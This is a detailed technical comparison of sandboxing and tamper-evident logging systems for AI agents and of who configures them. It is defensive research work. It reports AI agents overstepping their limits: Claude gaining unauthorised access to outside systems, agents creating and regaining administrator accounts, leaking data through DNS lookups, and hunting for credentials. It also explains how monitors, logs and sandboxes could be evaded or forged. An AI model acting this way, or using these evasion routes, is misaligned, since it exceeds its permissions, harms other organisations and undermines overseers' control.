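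A sandbox can also fail because someone set it up wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

Anthropic learned of these cases from stored transcripts. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed a group of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across that group in August while collecting material for METR, and it contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same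 four cases and no others as serious. Staff found the January case seven months later, far too late to prevent it, but without the transcripts Anthropic could not have told the affected organisation.

Repairs also need records. During the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The day before, agents running a different model had regained administrator access using material earlier agents had left behind, so a single leftover can undo a repair. Records from two companies also established who was responsible. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in to its own systems. A log containing only what the agents chose to report might have included none of this.

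Some newer controls use the same observations to stop an action and to record it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. T is effectively zero for the attempts it recognises, but it could still miss a harmful install hook, because the hook starts from an ordinary command.

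## Can one system both contain an agent and record what it does?

A malicious install hook does not appear among an agent's tool calls, but it still has to send stolen data out of the sandbox. Some newer systems therefore block every way out except a few channels run by a program outside the sandbox. That program allows or blocks each request and logs the decision.

If the agent can't get around this checkpoint or alter its log, the log covers everything that left the sandbox. A missing entry is then good evidence that no connection took place, whereas in PunkGo's log it may only mean that nobody reported the action. The checkpoint's log may still omit what happened inside the sandbox, and it usually shows where data went but not the data itself.

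NVIDIA argues that a security control is ineffective if the agent can decline to use it. PunkGo's logging tool for custom agents has this weakness. An agent cannot avoid a checkpoint on the only exit, so such a checkpoint comes closer to meeting Anderson's requirement that programs be unable to bypass a reference monitor.

### The exits in Tracekit Box

*Tracekit Box* presents an open-source system from October 2026. Its developer, Bravish Ghosh of Cygnux Labs, previously built a recorder called Tracekit. Tracekit passes each tool call to a signer, a separate program that allows or refuses the call and signs a record of its decision with a key the agent cannot reach. But an agent on an ordinary machine can open a connection or read a key without going through the signer, so Tracekit Box removes those routes.

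Tracekit Box gives each job its own Firecracker microVM with no network card. The microVM communicates over vsock with a background program on the host, which serves three channels. One carries commands and files, another carries network requests, and the third delivers settings at startup. Ghosh assumes that everything inside the microVM is hostile, including its operating-system kernel and the helper program that Tracekit Box installs there.

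| What crosses the boundary | What the host does | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Commands started from the host | Asks the signer before starting each one | Command line, working directory, environment and exit status |
| Outgoing connections | Asks the signer before connecting | Destination, port and type of connection |
| Secrets | Replaces a placeholder with the real key for approved sites | Name of the secret and the site, but never the value |
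| Model calls | Forwards the request to the model provider | Site, path, status and size |
| Changed files | Asks the signer about every file before writing any | Path, permissions and a hash of the new content |

The signer allows or refuses commands, connections and file changes before they happen. Secrets and model calls travel over connections it has already allowed, so it only signs a record of them.

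The first row may not cover the shell commands that a coding agent runs. If the agent runs inside the microVM, the host may start only one command, the agent itself, and the commands that the agent then runs get no records of their own. PunkGo's adapter would log each of these as a tool call, so its record is more detailed in this respect, though less trustworthy.

### One connection

Suppose the package installer in the microVM needs to download the missing library from npm. Tracekit Box handles the connection as follows:

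1. The installer sends its request to a small forwarder in the microVM, which passes it over vsock to a proxy on the host.
2. The proxy finds `registry.npmjs.org` on the operator's list of allowed sites and looks up its address. It refuses to continue if the address belongs to the host, a private network or a cloud provider's metadata service, which can give out credentials.
3. The proxy asks the signer about `https://registry.npmjs.org:443`. The signer applies its policy and signs a record of its decision.
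4. If the signer allows the connection, the proxy connects to the address it checked in step 2. It does not look up the name again, because the answer could have changed.
5. The proxy checks that the installer's opening message for the encrypted connection names the same site. Only then does it forward any data.

The signer later adds a second record with the outcome.

The malicious hook now tries to contact the attacker's server, which is not on the list. The proxy first checks whether the signer allows the connection. Even if it does, the proxy holds the connection for up to two minutes and refuses it unless a person on the host approves it. Unlike PunkGo's hold on a command, this hold takes effect before the connection is made, because the proxy makes the connection itself and can wait.

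The proxy also waits for approval before looking up an unlisted address, because the lookup itself can leak data. A program could put part of a stolen key in the name it looks up, and the query would go to the attacker's name server. The OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot used such lookups, which its network filter did not cover. Programs in a Tracekit Box microVM cannot send lookups directly because they have no network.

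### One file change

The microVM starts with a copy of the project that leaves out credential files and Git's internal directory. The agent's edits go to a separate virtual disk. When the job stops, the helper program turns the edits into a patch (a text description of the changes), which the host saves. The developer's files don't change until someone applies the patch.

Suppose the agent fixed the test by editing `src/parser.js`. When the developer applies the patch, Tracekit Box parses it under strict rules and checks that Git finds the same file names in it. It builds the new version of the file in a temporary directory and computes its hash. It then requests the signer's permission to write that content to that path. If the patch changes several files, the signer must approve every file before Tracekit Box writes any.

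Just before writing a file, Tracekit Box checks that the developer's copy has not changed. It then writes the file itself, so the hash in the record matches the content that reached the disk. A mutate entry in PunkGo does not assure this match because the kernel never inspects the file. However, Tracekit Box cannot undo a partly completed set of changes. If one write fails, it lists the files it has already written and leaves them in place.

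Some files, such as instructions for a project's automated builds, need separate consent because they affect later runs or other people's machines. Tracekit Box also rejects any patch with a path in Git's internal directory, so an altered Git hook cannot return with the agent's work.

The list of sensitive files does not include `package.json`, which names an npm project's dependencies. The malicious library can therefore return as an ordinary change unless the signer's policy or a reviewer catches it. Stacklok's *Your AI agent doesn’t deserve root access* presents a similar microVM tool, brood-box, in which a person reviews every change before it reaches the real project, but this helps only if the reviewer recognises the library as dangerous.

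### Placeholders for secrets

An agent often needs a secret, such as a GitHub token, to do its work. Tracekit Box lets the agent use the secret without having access to its value. The operator ties each secret to specific sites and to one header, a labelled field in a web request. For example, a GitHub token might be valid only for `api.github.com` in the `Authorization` header. Inside the microVM, the agent sees a placeholder instead of the token. The placeholder starts with `tkbox_GH_` and ends with 32 random-looking characters.

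When the agent sends the placeholder to GitHub in the right header, the host proxy replaces it with the real token. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the request, so Tracekit Box creates a certificate authority for each microVM that is valid only for the sites tied to a secret. If the placeholder appears in any other header, the proxy blocks the request and records an attempted leak. The proxy also removes the real token from any GitHub reply that contains it.

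The proxy cannot read the contents of most other encrypted connections. The hook could send the placeholder to an allowed site, but it would be useless there. The hook could still misuse the token without stealing it, for example by asking GitHub to publish a private project. The record would contain the token's name and the site, but not what the hook asked GitHub to do.

### When a record goes missing

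A system "fails closed" if it stops working when its protection fails. PunkGo's adapter instead lets the agent continue while the kernel is down. Tracekit Box won't start without a signer unless the operator explicitly turns recording off. If the signer stops responding during a job, Tracekit Box blocks every later command, connection and file change.

It also stops the microVM if it cannot save an important record, such as the use of a secret or a call to a model, and then logs that a record is missing. *Tracekit Box* explains that a reader who finds an unmarked gap cannot tell whether nothing happened or something happened and was not recorded.

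There are exceptions. If the signer fails to record how an allowed action ended, Tracekit Box counts the missing record and lets the job continue. It also records at most 20 of its own refusals a second for each microVM and only counts the rest, so an agent that repeats a forbidden request cannot flood the log.

Failing closed can make the operator lose a whole job's work. If the background program on the host crashes, the operator can no longer apply the agent's changes through Tracekit Box or export the record, and could lose an hour of legitimate work. That risk seems reasonable for an agent with production credentials, but a hobbyist may prefer PunkGo's approach.

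### What the exported record proves

At the end of a job, Tracekit Box exports the record as one file, called a bundle, and the information needed to check it as another. Anyone with both files can verify the record offline. The verification software checks each signature, the hash chain that links the records, and the signed root of a Merkle tree that contains the job's first and last records.

A successful check shows that nobody has changed the records since signing. It does not show that the agent did the right thing or even ran in a microVM. The bundle includes a statement about the microVM, but someone who controls the signer could sign a false one. The claim that the log covers every exit therefore depends on trusting whoever ran the job.

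How much trust this takes depends on where the signer runs. In every bundle that Ghosh reports, the signer ran under the same user account as the rest of Tracekit Box. The agent could not reach the key from inside the microVM, but any other program under that account could have forged records. If the signer had run under a separate account, only that account's owner and the machine's administrator could have done so. An outside witness that countersigned the tree's root would make later rewriting detectable, as it would for PunkGo.

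### Tests of Tracekit Box

Ghosh ran 13 end-to-end checks on a server with hardware virtualisation, and all passed in 28.5 seconds. In one, the signer rejected a command that would have shut it down. Others confirmed that the microVM had no network card and that the proxy blocked both the cloud metadata address and a secret in the wrong header. The longest check applied a new file to the project and exported a bundle of 64 records, which passed verification.

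These are scripted attacks on one exit at a time. Nobody has yet put a capable agent in Tracekit Box and told it to escape. Ghosh also has not measured how much the proxy and signer slow an agent down.

Ghosh tested some harder cases by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of odd input. Ghosh wrote 15 fuzz targets for the code that handles data from the microVM and outside servers. They exposed nine flaws, all since fixed. The most serious could have let a request to an approved site carry the real key to another site, while only the approved site appeared in the record. A bug in a checkpoint can therefore both break containment and make the log wrong.

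That matters because Tracekit Box contains about 25,600 lines of Go, excluding tests. It is much smaller than an operating-system kernel, but still too large to meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the whole monitor.

The project also includes a demonstration run with 102 signed records. The signer made 46 decisions, 7 about commands and 39 about connections, and logged a result for each. The other ten records covered events such as the start of the run, one use of a secret and two refusals. One was for `example.com`, which no one had approved, and the other was for the cloud metadata address.

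The signer's default policy flagged all 39 connections, including downloads from approved package sites, so the flags don't help a reviewer decide which connections to look at.

Two of the remaining gaps could together let an agent that escaped forge the signer's records. Tracekit Box runs Firecracker without the jailer, and the signer has to be on the same host. An agent that broke out through a bug in Firecracker would probably have the access of the account that runs Tracekit Box. In the setup Ghosh tested, that account could forge them. Ghosh lists the jailer as the most important missing protection and plans to support a signer on another machine.

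### OpenShell's supervisor

OpenShell is NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents under access rules. NVIDIA (2026) describes four components. A gateway manages the sandboxes and their policies. The sandbox limits which files and processes the agent can reach. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks outgoing requests and handles credentials. A policy prover uses formal logic to check that a policy grants no more access than the organisation's maximum.

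Inside the sandbox, a small program called the broker starts the agent and intercepts its attempts to open connections. The broker sends each request to the supervisor, which makes the connection if the policy allows it. NVIDIA says OpenShell keeps an audit trail of every decision to allow or deny.

OpenShell's rules can be more specific than a list of sites. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor can let an agent read data through a service but block it from making changes there. Red Hat says a policy can also apply to one program, so that the agent can reach GitHub while other programs in the sandbox cannot. In the installer example, such a rule could stop the hook from posting source code to a site that the agent needs.

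The comparison table in *Tracekit Box* lists OpenShell as not keeping keys outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's documentation for OpenShell 0.1 contradicts this. It describes placeholders that OpenShell replaces with real credentials only for approved destinations.

The supervisor is only as safe as the barrier between it and the agent. By default, OpenShell runs the two in separate containers, which share an operating-system kernel. An agent that took control of that kernel could change the supervisor's rules, read the real keys and edit the audit trail.

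### A second virtual machine in Airlock

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, moves OpenShell's supervisor and gateway into a separate virtual machine. The agent's machine and the supervisor's machine both run as trusted execution environments, using Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture to protect them from each other and from the host's operating-system kernel.

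The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk of its own. It has two virtual devices, one for network traffic and one for files, and the second machine operates both. The two machines exchange data through memory that the host cannot read. Trusted firmware, the low-level software beneath both machines, prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with anything else.

Suppose the install hook tries to open the credentials file. The request goes to the operating-system kernel in the agent's machine, and that kernel must request the file from the second machine. A monitor there checks the path against the policy, refuses the request and logs the refusal. This works even if the hook has taken over the agent's kernel, because the disk is on the second machine's side of the boundary. Tracekit Box would keep the file out of the microVM, but it would not record the attempt.

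When the agent needs a connection, the supervisor in the second machine checks the destination and connects on the agent's behalf. The real keys also stay in the second machine, so the agent would not have them even if it found another way onto the network.

Airlock's log covers file requests, connections and the policies in force. It records every file creation, rename and deletion, but combines reads and writes into one record per open file to keep the log manageable. It does not record the contents of network traffic or what the agent computes in memory. Its record of who made each request is less reliable, because the agent's own kernel supplies the process and user IDs.

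The second machine groups its records and sends each group to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. A new HTTPS connection has to wait until its record is in the ledger. File access does not wait, and the machine normally sends those records every two seconds. If nothing happens, it still sends a record every ten seconds so that a reader can tell an idle agent from a broken log.

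If an attacker later takes over the second machine, they can add false records but cannot rewrite those already in the ledger. They could, however, erase the last few seconds of file, lookup and unencrypted web records. Each ledger entry holds at most 8 KiB, so during busy periods the ledger keeps only a count and a fingerprint for some records, and the full versions exist only on the second machine. PunkGo's outside timestamps leave gaps longer than a few seconds.

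Airlock also uses remote attestation to show which software wrote the log. The hardware's signed statement about the second machine is the first record in the chain, and it identifies the key for the later records. An outsider can therefore check the software and policies that controlled an agent, whereas with Tracekit Box they would have to trust the operator for much of this.

### What Airlock assumes

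Abdollahi and colleagues assume that an attacker controls the agent and everything else in its machine, and that the host's operating system may be malicious and may help the agent. This attacker is much stronger than the one Zhang considers for PunkGo. Tracekit Box requires the host and its administrator to be honest.

The processor, the firmware and everything in the second machine still have to work correctly. That machine runs its own Linux kernel, the supervisor and the logging software. The old records are safe only if the ledger service is also trustworthy. The trusted computing base is therefore large, but a compromised agent can reach only a small part of it.

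Airlock's threat model excludes physical attacks and attempts to stop the system from running. Airlock reduces the number of hidden channels but does not close them all. For example, an agent and a malicious host could still communicate through the timing of certain hardware requests, the kind of leak Lampson thought nobody could fully eliminate.

The argument that the system is secure rests on its design and a written analysis, while the experiments measure speed. As with Tracekit Box, no reported test had a capable agent try to break out.

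### What Airlock costs

No commercial processor with Arm's technology was available when the researchers built the prototype. They used an emulator to check that it worked and a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board, to measure its speed. The board lacks the necessary hardware protection, so they imitated it in software. The timings are therefore estimates, and the prototype on the board did not have the security that the design is meant to provide.

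| Test | Comparison | Result with Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal between two virtual machines and back | 38.5 microseconds through the host | 9.9 microseconds |
| Network-style transfers between agent and supervisor | Both in one virtual machine | 51–70% lower throughput |
| File access, without forcing each write to disk | Direct disk access | At most 14% overhead |
| Small writes, each forced to disk | Direct disk access | 35% lower throughput and 2.5 times the delay |
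| Complete agent task, without the outside ledger | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |
| Complete agent task, with the outside ledger | 85.7 seconds | 95.0 seconds |

The speed comparison is between two ways for separate virtual machines to notify each other. Airlock's is quicker because its signals bypass the host, but this does not mean that Airlock is faster than ordinary OpenShell.

The drop in throughput is large, but even the slowest transfer reached 4.1 gigabits a second. The board's network card can handle only 2.5, so the internet connection would be the tighter limit for most downloads.

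*Airlock* reports in its abstract that file-system performance drops by under 15%, a figure that excludes small writes that a program forces to disk one at a time. Databases often write this way to avoid losing data in a crash, so an agent that tests a database could notice the slowdown.

The complete tasks are a better guide for most users. Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks six times in each setup, with OpenClaw as the agent. Airlock and its ledger together added 9.3 seconds, or about 11%. The agent spent most of its time waiting for the model, which hid much of the slowdown. Local work took a third longer even without the ledger. Part of that increase may come from how the researchers divided the board, which gave the agent's machine two processor cores with Airlock and three without it.

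The ledger's delay comes mostly from the network. Each new HTTPS connection waited an extra 259 milliseconds on average, and a task opened 14.6 of them, which gives

0.259 × 14.6 ≈ 3.8 seconds per task.

An agent that opened hundreds of connections would lose correspondingly more time. An outage at the ledger service would presumably stop new HTTPS connections, since they cannot open until their records are in the ledger.

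NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry, a similar checkpoint that runs on separate hardware, a BlueField-4 card with its own processor. The card sits on the agent's only path to the model, inspects the traffic and keeps tamper-evident records. It also examines the memory in which the agent runs, so it can detect some activity that never reaches an exit. NVIDIA says Sentry can contain a threat within milliseconds. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but the approach doesn't rely on the host's software.

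### Comparison with PunkGo

| | PunkGo | Tracekit Box | Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs commands | The agent, on the user's machine | The agent, in a microVM | The agent, in a protected virtual machine |
| Who contains them | Nobody, unless the operator adds a sandbox | Firecracker and the host proxy | The processor, the firmware and the second virtual machine |
| Who records | The PunkGo kernel, from submitted reports | The signer, from requests at the exits | The second virtual machine, with copies in an outside ledger |
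| What people must trust | The reports, the kernel and the machine's owner | The host, its administrator, Firecracker and the signer | The processor, the firmware, the second virtual machine and the ledger service |
| What stays unseen | Unreported actions and anything beneath a tool call | Activity inside the microVM and the contents of most connections | The agent's computations, the contents of connections and hidden channels |

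These systems would record the installer example differently. PunkGo would record a successful install command. Tracekit Box would also record the connection to the package registry and the hook's refused attempt to connect to the attacker. Airlock would record both of those connections and the attempt to open the credentials file, but not the install command itself.

No single log is best for every purpose. An investigator needs the tool calls to learn what the agent was trying to do, and the log from the machine's exits to learn what left it. An operator could keep both and compare them, as long as they never treat the agent's own account as proof of what crossed the boundary.

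PunkGo is also much easier to install, because it needs neither hardware virtualisation nor a special processor. It may be enough for someone who mainly wants a history of an agent's work, but the other two systems can provide much stronger evidence that no stolen key left the machine.

### Permitted actions

Neither Tracekit Box nor Airlock checks whether a permitted action was right. If the hook published source code on an approved site, both systems would record a permitted connection. *Tracekit Box* also warns about allowed sites that fetch data on a user's behalf. The system's preset for the Go programming language includes one such site, which an agent could use to pass project data to a server of its choice. Airlock's threat model likewise excludes misuse of services that the policy allows.

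A narrower policy can prevent some of this. Anthropic's false police tip required a model to submit a form, so a rule that let the model read websites but not send anything to them would have blocked the tip. OpenShell can enforce such a rule, and its policy prover can check that a new policy does not exceed the organisation's limit. But someone still has to decide that the agent only needs to read, and the prover will not detect a limit that is too generous.

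## Who sets up the sandbox in agent products today?

PunkGo leaves the choice of such limits to the actor, so an agent is supposed to set up its own sandbox. This fits poorly with Zhang's threat model, which assumes that an agent may produce any output. If a malicious web page causes the agent to skip the sandbox, PunkGo's log won't show it, because none of the required fields in an execute action records whether the command ran in one.

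### Who "the actor" is

Zhang's design combines the model and the harness into one untrusted party, although they differ a great deal in what they can enforce.

The model can request that one command run inside a container and the next run outside it. Rules in its prompt don't fix this, because later text can override them.

The harness is ordinary software, so it can start a sandbox before it passes on the model's first command. The boundary holds as long as the agent cannot change the harness. That is not a safe assumption for every product, because general-purpose assistants such as OpenClaw can install skills written by strangers and modify their own code. In all four assistants that Pirch and colleagues tested, the checks on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who takes over the text-processing code may therefore be able to bypass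 the checks too.

The operator can set the firmest boundary, for example by starting the whole harness inside a microVM or under a restricted account. The agent then has to break out of a boundary that was in place before it started. PunkGo's records may identify the operator, because each agent must declare its creator. Zhang could have assigned sandboxing to the creator, but the paper names only "the actor".

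Still, there is a good case for keeping the sandbox out of PunkGo. A sandbox would add code for starting containers, preparing disk images and filtering network traffic to the program that people have to trust to keep an accurate log. Without that code, the kernel is small enough that Zhang hopes to have a computer check proofs of its correctness. Its core also contains no "unsafe" Rust, which is code that can bypass some of the language's memory protections.

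Different tasks also need different sandboxes. An agent that edits documents needs only one folder and no network access, while an agent that builds software may need Docker and a package registry. A single built-in sandbox would probably give the first agent too much access or the second too little.

If "the actor" meant the person who created and configured the agent, PunkGo could keep the advantages of a small kernel and of letting users choose a sandbox for each task.

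### A runtime that enforces the limits

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose a runtime that contains the agent. The model and the agent's own code are outside the runtime's trusted computing base, and every call to a model, a tool or stored memory must go through the runtime. They argue that many existing controls are optional or easy to bypass. For example, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks policies from inside the agent's own process, so other code in that process can change the rules or skip the check.

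In the installer example, AgentKernel would work out which files, network addresses and name lookups the installer may use. A privileged background program would load this list into eBPF probes in the operating-system kernel before the installer starts. The install hook would inherit the same limits, so the background program would pause it if it tried to open the credentials file, even though the original command looked harmless.

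Several parties contribute to the list:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

Here S_dev is the set of permissions that the agent's developer declared, S_ops is the set that the operator granted, and S_ctx is the set that the runtime allows in the current situation. The agent gets only the permissions that appear in all three sets. Suppose the developer declares the project folder, npm and GitHub, and the operator grants the project folder, npm and a company database. If the runtime allows all of these, the agent gets the project folder and npm. It does not get GitHub, because the operator did not grant it, or the database, because the developer did not declare it.

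This rule prevents one careless party from giving the agent access that another has withheld. It does not help if every party grants too much access. Zou and colleagues leave open who should write an agent's permissions.

The design also has a large trusted computing base, which includes a central registry of agent identities, the runtime, the eBPF part of Linux and language models that judge doubtful inputs and actions. Zou and colleagues acknowledge its size and have not yet thoroughly tested the design's speed and security under realistic conditions. This supports Zhang's preference for a small kernel, since a program that enforces everything is much harder to check than one that keeps a log.

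The operator also has to do some of the work. AgentKernel's guarantees fail if the agent has another way to reach its tools or data, such as a login already stored on the machine. Zou and colleagues call closing off those routes "a deployment responsibility". The protections of NVIDIA's OpenShell would also fail if someone ran the agent outside it.

### The vendor runs everything

With Claude Managed Agents, customers don't need to build a sandbox because Anthropic runs the agent on its own servers. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the service originally kept the harness, the session log, the code written by the model and credentials in one container. An attacker's text therefore "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment" to steal tokens, which the attacker could use to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Also, if the container failed, the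 whole session was lost.

Anthropic then split the agent into a harness, a sandbox and a session. The harness sends the sandbox a tool's name and input and gets text back. The session is an append-only log of model calls, tool calls and results, which Anthropic keeps outside the harness and the sandbox.

If a sandbox fails, the harness reports an error to the model and can start another sandbox. If the harness fails, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. Sessions also start faster because the model can begin work before a container is ready. The median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%.

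Credentials for many outside services stay in a vault. When the agent calls one of these services, a proxy fetches the credential and makes the call, so neither the sandbox nor the harness needs to hold it. For Git, Anthropic uses the access token to set up the repository when the sandbox starts. The agent can then push code without handling the token, though a malicious install hook might also be able to push code this way.

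This is much like the separation Zhang wanted between the log and the sandbox, except that one company supplies both. The agent's commands can't reach the log, but like other logs of tool calls, it probably wouldn't record an install hook opening a file. The log may also not be permanent, because customers can delete a session's history.

Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) says that customers define "the task, the tools, and the guardrails" and Anthropic runs the agent. One of the most important guardrails is the sandbox's network access. In "limited" mode, the sandbox can reach only approved hosts, while in "unrestricted" mode it can reach the whole internet except hosts on a general blocklist. Anthropic tells customers to use limited mode "unless the agent must reach sites you cannot list in advance".

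The default doesn't always match this advice. According to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, environments that developers create through the API "default to unrestricted networking", while those from Claude Studio start in limited mode. If a developer leaves the API default unchanged, the install hook could not take the keys in the vault, but it could send the project's source code to a stranger.

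The service has the tools to prevent this. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* reports that the service uses gVisor and a proxy that inspects encrypted outgoing traffic. Anthropic maintains both, but the customer has to choose which destinations to allow.

### The customer supplies the sandbox

In May 2026, Anthropic began a public beta of self-hosted sandboxes for companies that don't want an agent to work on their files in someone else's cloud. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that the agent loop stays on Anthropic's servers, while "tool execution moves to your own configured environment".

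The customer runs a program called a worker, which Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes. Suppose the customer asks the agent to fix the failing test:

1. Anthropic puts the session in a queue.
2. The customer's worker collects it and downloads the agent's skills and stored memory.
3. The model, still on Anthropic's servers, requests the install command.
4. The worker runs the command on the customer's side and sends the result back.

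Anthropic's *Security model* divides security responsibilities between Anthropic and the customer. Anthropic handles "session and work queue integrity, multitenant isolation, and agent-context minimization". Multitenant isolation means keeping different customers apart. The customer's responsibilities, listed under "What you own", include the quality of the sandbox image, its protections while running and its outgoing network access. The page warns that "Anthropic does not inspect or verify your sandbox image" and recommends removing unneeded Linux capabilities, running as an ordinary user and making the root file system read-only.

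If the customer's image contains cloud credentials and the customer's firewall allows all outgoing traffic, the install hook can steal the credentials even if every part that Anthropic runs works correctly. The arrangement suits a company with a security team that already manages containers and firewalls. A small company that chooses it mainly for privacy could get a weaker sandbox than Anthropic would have provided.

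The privacy benefit also has limits. Anthropic promises in its announcement that files and repositories stay within the customer's perimeter, but according to its documentation, tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic because the model needs them to decide what to do next. If the agent reads a confidential file, the text it reads leaves the perimeter. Anthropic also notes that self-hosted environments do not limit the web search and web fetch tools, which have separate settings, so the customer's firewall does not cover everything the agent does online.

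A customer can also rent the sandbox from Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel, which adds a third company. Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents* states that the agent loop runs on Anthropic's platform, while Cloudflare provides the sandboxes and the controls on outgoing traffic. The providers' security features differ. Cloudflare offers microVMs and lighter forms of isolation, Modal has its own container system, and Vercel's firewall adds credentials to requests after they leave the sandbox. The customer has to compare these protections and set the rules. After an incident, an investigator might need Anthropic's session log, the provider's network records and the customer's settings to work out what went wrong.

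OpenAI also lets customers choose who runs each part. With its Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers, "your application runs the harness", according to OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*. With its Agents API, OpenAI runs the harness, and the customer adds an environment when the agent needs files or computing power. OpenAI's *Architecture* lists the options for this environment as "a remote sandbox, your laptop, a Docker container, or an AWS Lambda function". The environment therefore need not be a sandbox. An agent that runs commands on an ordinary laptop may have access to everything in the owner's account, even when OpenAI runs the harness.

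### The user switches it on

A local coding agent runs on the developer's own machine, which often also holds their personal logins. Octopus Deploy, which makes software for deploying applications, writes, "Each developer is responsible for their own local agent". Its article describes a local agent that searched the machine's settings for credentials it could use to upload a file.

Even when the vendor includes a sandbox with the agent, the user controls the machine and can usually decide whether to use the sandbox, which directories to share with it and when to make an exception.

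With SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Claude Code on Macs, the user starts the sandbox and controls which of the Mac's files the agent can reach. Its developer, Prasakis, wanted it to feel like working directly on the Mac. When the user types `sclaude` in a project directory, SideKernel starts a microVM, shares the directory with it and opens Claude Code inside. The user has to approve the transfer of any file from elsewhere on the Mac. A proxy on the Mac adds Claude's login details to requests, so the agent can use them without having a copy.

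Prasakis documents the remaining risks. The agent "may read, edit or destroy anything in the mounted directory", and a malicious agent could open a network port that SideKernel automatically makes available on the Mac. The user can save installed packages for later sessions, which would also save any malicious package.

SideKernel leaves outgoing traffic open until someone turns on a "kill switch", which blocks everything except Claude's own service. In the running example, the switch would stop the installer from downloading the missing library. The user would have to turn it off just when the install hook was about to run, and the hook could then send the project to any server. SideKernel does not yet let users approve individual sites, though Docker Sandboxes does.

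The main arrangements divide the work as follows:

| System | Who runs the harness | Who supplies the limits | Who decides what they allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| PunkGo | The actor | The actor | The actor |
| AgentKernel | The operator | The runtime | The developer, the operator and the runtime |
| Managed Agents in Anthropic's cloud | Anthropic | Anthropic | The customer, with defaults from Anthropic |
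| Managed Agents with a self-hosted sandbox | Anthropic | The customer or a sandbox provider | The customer |
| SideKernel | The user | SideKernel, once the user starts it | The user |

### Sandboxing the tools or the whole agent

In Managed Agents, the harness runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, while SideKernel puts the harness inside with everything else. Where the harness runs determines which parts of the agent a malicious program can reach.

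Keeping the harness outside the sandbox protects its credentials, approval rules and log from the commands it runs. If the install hook takes over the sandbox, it still has to break into the harness to reach them. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* recommends this separation and advises developers to assume that attackers will try "prompt-injection and exfiltration".

The harness still has to process each command's output, and a bug in that processing could let an attacker run code with the harness's own access. On a laptop, that may be the developer's full account. Plug-ins that run inside the harness already have the same access.

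An attacker may not need a bug. If the output contains a malicious instruction and the model follows it, the model can call a different tool through the harness, such as one that sends email. That tool may run outside the sandbox with valid credentials.

Sandboxing the whole agent deals better with faults in the harness and with plug-ins. Pirch and colleagues describe "wrapper" systems, such as NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which run an existing agent inside a secure environment. Their developers avoid the difficult and error-prone work of rebuilding the agent's security from within. A wrapper can also confine tools that the harness's checks miss.

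As in Anthropic's original single container, however, the install hook may be able to reach the harness, its log and any key stored beside it. SideKernel avoids part of this problem by keeping Claude's login details on the Mac. An operator could similarly protect the log by sending each entry to a program outside the sandbox.

An operator can also use both methods, with the harness in one sandbox and the tools in another. In a talk quoted by Octopus Deploy, the computer scientist Dawn Song recommends splitting an agent into components, each with its own container and only the privileges it needs. Using both methods gives the strongest protection of the three options, but someone has to configure several boundaries and the connections between them.

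Octopus Deploy doubts that "sandbox" is a useful term for many of the specialised agents that companies share among their staff. Such an agent may only call fixed tools that look up a record or send a message, and these can be protected by the same login checks, firewalls and request limits as ordinary web services. This argument is reasonable when the company wrote the tool and gave it narrow permissions. The argument doesn't apply to a tool that runs scripts written by the model or installs unfamiliar packages, and Octopus Deploy accepts that generated scripts need a sandbox.

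### How often people use a sandbox

Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 publicly available agent projects, from small tools to large commercial systems. The list dates from 23 March 2026. Wei used open-source code for 67 projects and other public evidence for the remaining three, including a leaked copy of Claude Code's source. AI agents helped search the material, and human researchers made the final judgments. In a check of 15 projects, the researchers initially agreed on 94% of the entries.

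Of the 70 projects, 17% had no isolation, 45% ran commands in a separate process, 31% used containers and 7% used WebAssembly, a format that lets programs run with tightly restricted access. A separate process can protect the harness from a crash, but if it runs under the developer's account, it can normally still read the developer's files. Up to 62% of the projects may therefore have had nothing to stop an install hook from accessing the credentials file.

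Records were even less common. Wei found no audit trail in 40% of the projects and only basic text logs in 35%. Structured records were kept by 20%, and 5% (three or four projects) had a tamper-evident log. PunkGo's tamper-evident log is therefore unusual, though its lack of a sandbox is fairly common.

Wei also reports that every project with containers had a policy engine, a component that applies rules to an agent's actions, compared with 23% of the others. Developers who add one protection would plausibly add another, but some of the figures behind this comparison cannot be right. Wei reports that 89% of all projects had both containers and structured safety controls, although only 31% had containers at all. The counts for each feature seem safer to use than the figures for how often features occur together.

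The counts are weak evidence of how people run these agents, because a popular product and an obscure one each count as one project, and a project can include a sandbox that its users never turn on. Zou and colleagues give the example of Letta, a server for agents with long-term memory. It offers three ways to run tools and defaults to one with no isolation.

Prasakis surveyed users directly. The online questionnaire had 80 respondents, of whom 68 used AI coding agents. Among those 68:

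- 26 people (38.2%) currently used a sandbox.
- 7 people (10.3%) had used one in the past.
- 35 people (51.5%) had never used one.

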